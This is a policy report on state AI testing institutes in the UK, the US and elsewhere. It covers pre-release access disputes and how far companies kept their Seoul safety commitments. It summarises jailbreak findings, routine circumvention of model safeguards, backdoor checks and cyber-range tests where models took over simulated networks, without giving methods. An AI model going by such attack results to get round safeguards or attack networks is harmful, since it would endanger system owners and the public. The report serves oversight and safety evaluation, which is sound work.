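The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article that proposes UK AISI as the future regulator. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, they concern the reporting and review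 of serious AI incidents. The amendments could give the government much better information, but they fall some way short of giving UK AISI a right to inspect models.

### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025. He told the Munich Security Conference that its scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. They would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and ways AI could undermine human control (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The government nonetheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", Jennings-Trace reports in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

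These two statements are not quite consistent, because the institute's original remit included bias and misinformation. In practice, the government seems to have removed the work on bias and kept most of the rest. The institute has since published a large study of how AI models persuade people, a subject close to misinformation.

Loss of control has, if anything, become more prominent, though it might seem the risk furthest from "security". In a November 2026 letter to Burnham, the institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The new name therefore changed little about the work on frontier AI, and matters most to those who had objected at Bletchley that governments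 were neglecting present harms.

### The US institute and its conversion into US CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurements and technical standards, mostly for voluntary use, and does not regulate companies. The institute could draw on NIST's expertise in measurement and long experience of working with industry, but it had no enforcement powers. It received a budget of $10 million in March 2024.

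Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, in January 2025. The institute outlived the order under which Biden had created it, and on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, converted it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for far too long. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* listed its new tasks:

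- help companies to develop voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
- assess American and foreign systems, and look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the foreign ones;
- guard against what the administration regards as excessive regulation by other governments.

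The first two largely continue the work of the old institute. The others add a national purpose that the Bletchley participants did not have in mind. US CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek combines both. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

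That is a useful safety finding, and the old institute might well have published it. But the evaluators also compared prices and adoption, and Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates". Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders cannot repeat the full evaluation. Even if all the figures are correct, a body that has to test models impartially and also promote its own country's industry has an obvious conflict of interest.

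In 2025 Lutnick also made US CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that month it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

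### US CAISI under the 2026 executive order

The White House then gave much of the authority over testing to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review of frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the procedure. The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, had only a consulting role, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

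The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. US CAISI, the body with the most experience of testing commercial models, therefore received no leading role in designing the review. *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (The National Law Review, 2026) noted that Trump also ruled out reading the order as permitting mandatory licensing.

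A few days later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told US CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. US CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, so the restriction looks less temporary than officials had suggested.

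In October the body took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, his order defined the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The change in wording therefore did not by itself give the body any new task.

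A change in who directs the work may matter more. The administration planned to move three senior officials from US CAISI to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CNA also reported that US CAISI "plays a role" in the framework for testing models before deployment. Public accounts of its position under the order give little more detail than that. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI published a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with US CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

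### Institutes elsewhere

The table compares the main bodies outside the UK, the United States and Canada. The figures come from different years, and some describe plans. A dash means no reliable figure is available.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Government decision; part of a public IT agency | – | About 23 (2024) | Guidance on evaluation, standards |
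| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from a research centre of 2022 | Government designation; based at Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | – | Research on testing and safe model design |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such a body | 10 to 20 billion won a year (2024 plan) | At least 30 (2024 plan) | Research on risks, evaluation |
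| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | Up to 200 million rupees at first | – | Research with partner institutions on Indian data and languages |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, still being set up in May 2026 | Government decision; part of the industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | – | Testing and advice to government (planned) |
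| EU AI Office | May 2024 | The EU's AI Act; part of the European Commission | – | More than 100 (2025) | Supervision of general-purpose models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None in statute; a network of existing institutions | – | – | Research, and exchanges with foreign institutes |

Most of these bodies are small. UK AISI's annual budget is about eleven times that of the Singapore institute at October 2026 exchange rates. Small size is not necessarily a failure, because few of the leading developers are based in these countries and a small institute can do useful work on local languages or standards. But with institutes this small, most governments could not independently check a frontier model even if a company provided one.

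The Chinese association is the hardest to compare with the others. It brings together universities and research institutes, several with close ties to the state, and gives foreign institutes a point of contact. Unlike UK AISI, it is not a government testing agency, and its members have no public mandate to test Chinese companies' models before release.

### Asking and compelling

Suppose that a government's experts suspect that a new model could help someone to build a biological weapon, and the developer refuses to let them examine it. UK AISI can ask again, warn ministers and publish what it knows. The EU AI Office has more options. The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through the office. It can:

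- require the developer to provide documents and information;
- evaluate the model, with access through a technical interface or to the source code;
- require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer in the example could therefore face a fine for the refusal alone. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

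The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market. The office can fine companies, but unlike a medicines regulator, it does not have to approve a product before release. By early December 2026 its powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time to judge how willing the Commission is to use them against large American companies.

There is a reasonable argument for institutes that can only request access to models. Engineers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish their employer, and developers have often given US CAISI models with reduced safeguards, which makes for better tests. But companies can end this cooperation whenever they want. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued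 to work closely with Anthropic. However, the institute had no legal right to the model.

The US government can compel AI companies, though not through US CAISI. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. US CAISI apparently tested one of them days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The officials who could block a model were separate from the testers and had no duty to follow their advice.

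### Mandate, money and survival

Neither the UK AISI nor the US CAISI has a statutory mandate. The UK AISI rests on ministerial decisions, and recent ones have added to its tasks. Burnham has asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the same announcement, he offered its expertise to help companies evaluate their models, but companies may decline the offer.

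US CAISI's mandate comes from Lutnick's directives and the president's AI policy, and officials have overridden parts of it simply by issuing an instruction. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. As of July 2026, the bill had only reached the committee stage.

The US has most of the leading AI developers but spends much less than the UK on its testing body. US CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one because it also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan towards US CAISI's budget. Both calculations put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, which is consistent with Mint's figure.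 Transformer also found that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as US CAISI.

Both bodies have survived in the narrow sense that they still exist. UK AISI has worked under three prime ministers and outlasted the department that housed it. Its latest move still risks losing staff. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

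US CAISI has survived a change of president and kept testing models, but it has become far less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In November the head of NIST was also running US CAISI as acting director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this closeness could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Without published assessments, outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

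The institutes' names are a poor guide to what they do. When Lutnick renamed the US institute in 2025, its purpose also changed, but it continued to test American models. A year later, with no change of name, US CAISI stopped publishing reports, which reduced its usefulness to other governments more than the 2025 changes had.

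## Do governments get to test new models before release?

The British and American institutes now test many of the most capable models before release, but only because the developers let them. At Bletchley on 2 November 2023, companies recognised the value of outside testing, and the UK said they had also agreed to give its new institute access to their next models. Little came of this for about half a year. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes early access to new models in late 2024, and by 2026 pre-release testing had become fairly routine. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked these two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

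### How a pre-deployment test works

A test starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer of frontier models now took part. Its list of five leaves out Meta and Amazon, which both backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The American agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to NIST, but the public knows little about their terms. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three newest agreements.

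The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually through a connection to its own computers so that the weights stay with the company. Ideally, testers get one version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do for someone who has bypassed them, and another with safeguards, to measure how hard they are to bypass. US CAISI can also work in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies, which helps when the correct answer to a test question is secret.

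The governments at Bletchley did not set a minimum period for testing. Trump's executive order of June 2026 mentions up to 30 days, but developers may offer less time or none. Time matters because the tests have become long. In a UK AISI exercise from late 2026, the median successful run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten runs of that length, one after another, would take almost 18 days. Testers can run several at once, but they still have to read the records, find out why an attempt failed and repair any faults in the test.

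Most tests cover cyber attacks, dangerous uses of biology and chemistry, the model's ability to work for long periods without supervision, and the strength of its safeguards. The simplest method is a set of questions with known answers. For harder tasks, testers give the model software tools and a simulated environment, then compare its results with those of older models or human specialists. They also try to talk or trick the model into breaking its own rules, a practice called red teaming.

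The developer normally sees the findings before the public does, so that it can fix problems. Ministers and security agencies may see them early too. UK AISI gave the prime minister its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before it published them on 1 December 2026, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government decides whether to publish. US CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

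A bad test result cannot by itself stop a release in either country. The developer may fix the model, limit who can use it, postpone the launch or release it as planned. The US government has other ways to intervene, and in 2026 it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer found that US CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision.

### The complaints of 2024

The UK institute was supposed to be ready for models due for release in 2024, but early that year it did not have enough unreleased models to test. Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not given it access before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having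 to satisfy separate testers in every country.

Both objections had some merit. Developers often change a model until shortly before launch, so an early test may examine a version that is never released, and a late test leaves no time to act on the results. A company that sells worldwide also has good reason to avoid a dozen overlapping tests. But the companies could have foreseen these difficulties just as easily in November 2023, when they were happy to have the British government welcome their commitments.

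The institute meanwhile tested models that were already public. In May 2024 it published results for five of them without naming the models or their makers. All five were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. Several answered expert questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates, but even the best could complete only short tasks without supervision. The tests gave the institute practice and the public some information, but by then anyone could use the models, and readers could not tell which companies' safeguards had failed.

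The first well-documented exception came in June 2024, when Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. UK AISI shared its results with the American institute under the memorandum of understanding the two had signed in April.

### The first joint tests

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and published their findings on 19 November. They also tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, and published those findings on 18 December. Each developer received the results before releasing its model.

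Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development for both Claude and o1, but covered safeguards only for Claude.

The American institute gave both models the same 40 public cybersecurity exercises. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of them, one exercise fewer than the best older model (35%). OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, including three that no other model in the comparison had solved. In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most research tasks, though it improved considerably with specialised software. In AI development, Claude was somewhat better than the older models, and o1 was roughly level with the best of them.

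The clearest finding was that both institutes could routinely get round Claude's safeguards, though they noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. By the time this became public, Anthropic had released the model anyway. Anthropic alone made that decision, which may well have been reasonable given the model's modest abilities.

The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Even so, a year after Bletchley, two governments had examined unreleased models from two leading developers and published what they found. The UK had kept its word in the narrow sense that it tested models released in 2024, though it had missed several of that year's most important launches.

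### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The best-known government test so far concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic judged the model too capable at cyber attacks for general release and instead offered it to selected American companies that run important technology, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in a simulated company network that its staff call "The Last Ones". The task is a chain of 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it, and the institute estimated that a human specialist would need about 20 hours. A chain is harder than a set of separate exercises because the model has to keep track of what it has found, recover from mistakes and choose its own next step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.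 It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65% by the usual statistical standard. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give about an 83% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures do not alert anyone.

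That last condition matters because the simulation had no defenders to alert. UK AISI itself described the network as small and weakly defended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result therefore showed that a model could carry out a long attack by itself against an easy target, but not that it could break into a well-run bank.

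*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) notes that UK AISI published its results within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that two days later the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the greater risk and how to respond. In the United States, the White House reportedly sought access to the model for its own agencies. Tom's Hardware reported that by early May, Mythos had prompted the White House to consider a mandatory review of new models before release. The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

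It is hard to say whether the test influenced Anthropic. The company announced its restricted release before UK AISI published anything. But according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. The institute's private findings may have contributed to Anthropic's caution, or merely confirmed what the company already knew.

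The test also became outdated quickly. UK AISI built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", had stronger protections and no deliberately planted route for an attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, said his staff had expected the test to last much longer.

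Help Net Security reported that UK AISI attached many caveats to this result. The models ran without their safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a fault in the simulation gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. The NCSC still advised organisations to revise their risk assessments. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the findings appeared.

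### The dispute over British access

British officials were worried about losing access to new models some time before it happened. In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, from the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika.

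Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved American organisations only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold it back, but they had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment. At the launch, the company had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

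The British government responded to the report but did not deny it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in parliament on 9 September, the reply LBC quoted from the prime minister was about AI and national security in general.

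De Zoete gave the clearest official account that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee, which the institute published. He acknowledged that UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had it. The institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, he wrote, including GPT-6 Astra. The letter did not confirm that the White House was responsible for the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

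That allegation came on 24 September. Politico, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

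The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is sensible, because a model that finds weaknesses in widely used software is dangerous to whoever fixes their software last. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so delaying British testers moves some of the risk to the UK.

The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with that model. Officials may also have applied the policy unevenly, or described a recent request as settled practice.

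On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. He did not name the other models.

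Argon was an odd choice of proof because it is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that access to OpenAI's models continued. It remains unclear whether UK AISI ever received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it, so the restriction probably lasted longer. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, from its launch to the reported reversal.

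| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 in September | Confirmed in de Zoete's published letter |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Confirmed by the Cabinet Office and de Zoete |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | Reported from unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of such a request | Suspected by some British officials, unconfirmed |
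| The White House dropped its request | Reported by the Telegraph |
| UK AISI was testing the newest models on 12 October | Confirmed by Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon |

The office behind the reported request has since also gained influence over the American testers. Under the October plan, senior US CAISI staff were to report to its head, Sean Cairncross, and another White House official. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If the White House again wants to decide who tests a model and in what order, it will have more direct control over the process.

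### Does voluntary access work?

Governments have done a lot of testing through voluntary access. US CAISI has run evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Some of these findings evidently reach the developers. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with several discoveries, though neither credits US CAISI with any.

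Safeguards have also improved roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, by DSIT's measure. The companies' own work presumably accounts for much of this, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the government tests contributed. But the improvement is consistent with the claim that companies listen to testers they have invited in.

The arrangement is weakest when a company or its government has a reason to refuse. The developer chooses which model to share, when to share it and what to do about the results. A company could share most of its models and withhold the one that most needs testing. Mythos 5.1 came close to this. Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the main areas that UK AISI was set up to test.

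Some British politicians have concluded that the government needs legal powers. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. Neither gives UK AISI a right to see a model before release. Farrell makes a related argument for Europe, proposing to combine British technical skill with the EU's power to enforce rules.

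Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. Such a law would help if a company were unwilling to allow testing, but much less if the US government were. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in the UK, so the condition would not have applied to it. If the US government formally prohibited the export of a model, a British law could hardly oblige an American company to break American law. The UK has no comparable developer of its own to rely on instead.

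Narayan seemed to accept this in October. He was confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute prepare for less access by helping British testing firms grow and by researching ways to verify what AI systems and their developers do. Both ideas are sensible. UK AISI can already build on Inspect, its free testing software, which institutes and independent testers in several countries use, though such software is useful only to those who have a model to test.

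## Have AI companies kept the promises they made in Seoul?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep within limits. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed have published a framework. Most of these frameworks are vague, and several companies have since weakened theirs, including the promise not to develop or deploy such models. Legislators in the EU, South Korea and some American states have turned other parts of the pledge into law.

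### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul company commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK updated its list (MLex, 2025). Three of the 20 are Chinese, although China's government had not joined the agreements on testing and risk thresholds.

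AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, has eight numbered commitments. The companies undertook mainly to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- describe how they would keep risks below these thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
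- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds;
- tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, and how outsiders were involved.

They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This was the only commitment with a date.

The promise to stop is stronger than anything companies had accepted at Bletchley, but how much it requires depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. A company would keep its promise whether it stopped when a model could help a novice make a known chemical weapon or only when a model could design a new one. Each company also evaluates its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

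Governments did not appoint anyone to judge compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this arrangement self-referential because the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Each host government provides its own summit secretariat, so the officials who secured a promise have usually left that role by the time it is due. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent secretariat that could follow up with the companies.

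Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international scientific report, welcomed the commitments in the British announcement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the British technology department, when asked whether voluntary promises were enough, replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

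### Who published a framework

Three of the 16 companies had a framework before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and keeps a list of published frameworks. The table combines several versions of its list.

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul commitments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
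| Published later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Published in early February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft in February 2025, completed later | xAI |
| Published after the Paris summit | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the original 16 companies therefore had a finished document by the deadline. Nvidia signed only days before the deadline, so its delay is more understandable than that of companies that had almost nine months to prepare.

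The last two rows show the position in December 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies without a framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR treats both as special cases, whereas *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the promise. The second count is closer to the wording of the commitments, which required a framework "focused on severe risks".

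Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Some of the other companies without one may no longer build models near the frontier, and the commitments cover only frontier models. But they all promised to publish a framework, and the limit to frontier models hardly excuses companies that still release competitive general-purpose models.

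Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the whole promise. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every part of it. Although Meta and xAI had both published something by then, Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) lists them among the companies that failed to do so.

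### How good are the frameworks?

METR has compared the companies' frameworks but does not grade them. The companies generally describe how they will test for severe risks, protect model weights from theft, add safeguards before deployment and hold themselves accountable, but their commitments in these areas may not be equally strong.

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the results and marked frameworks down for phrases such as "may consider".

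Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could improve considerably by adopting commitments that at least one competitor already considers practical.

The Seoul commitments specifically cover several of the areas where companies scored lowest. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, so outsiders cannot judge in advance whether those safeguards would be adequate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

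SaferAI assessed only companies' written policies, and some companies do not follow their own policies. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. xAI's framework had committed it to sharing such results. Grok 4 also exceeded cyber thresholds in the draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version it released in August 2025.

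The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Safety frameworks are one of the index's six areas. The table shows these grades alongside SaferAI's scores and the institute's earlier grades from *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

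| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher because its framework described threats and later monitoring more explicitly, while Google's used more discretionary language. The one-point difference is too small to mean much. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw more evidence and could decide how much weight to give each part.

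Both assessors also have interests in the outcome. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third in its ranking with 24%. In its wider index, the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence. Neither fact invalidates the results, and both assessors found the same main weaknesses, vague thresholds and little independent oversight, which makes that finding fairly reliable.

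It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks internally. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had substantially implemented theirs, but these are their own statements. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews.

### Changes that companies did not announce

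The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach if it tells the public and explains why. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how well companies do this. It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions that seven companies made to their public frameworks, and compares each change with the company's own explanation.

Of the 306 existing commitments that companies materially changed, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. In the revisions they explained, companies did not properly identify 64% of the changes. They omitted about half of these from the explanation and mentioned only the general subject of the rest, without specifying what had changed. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%).

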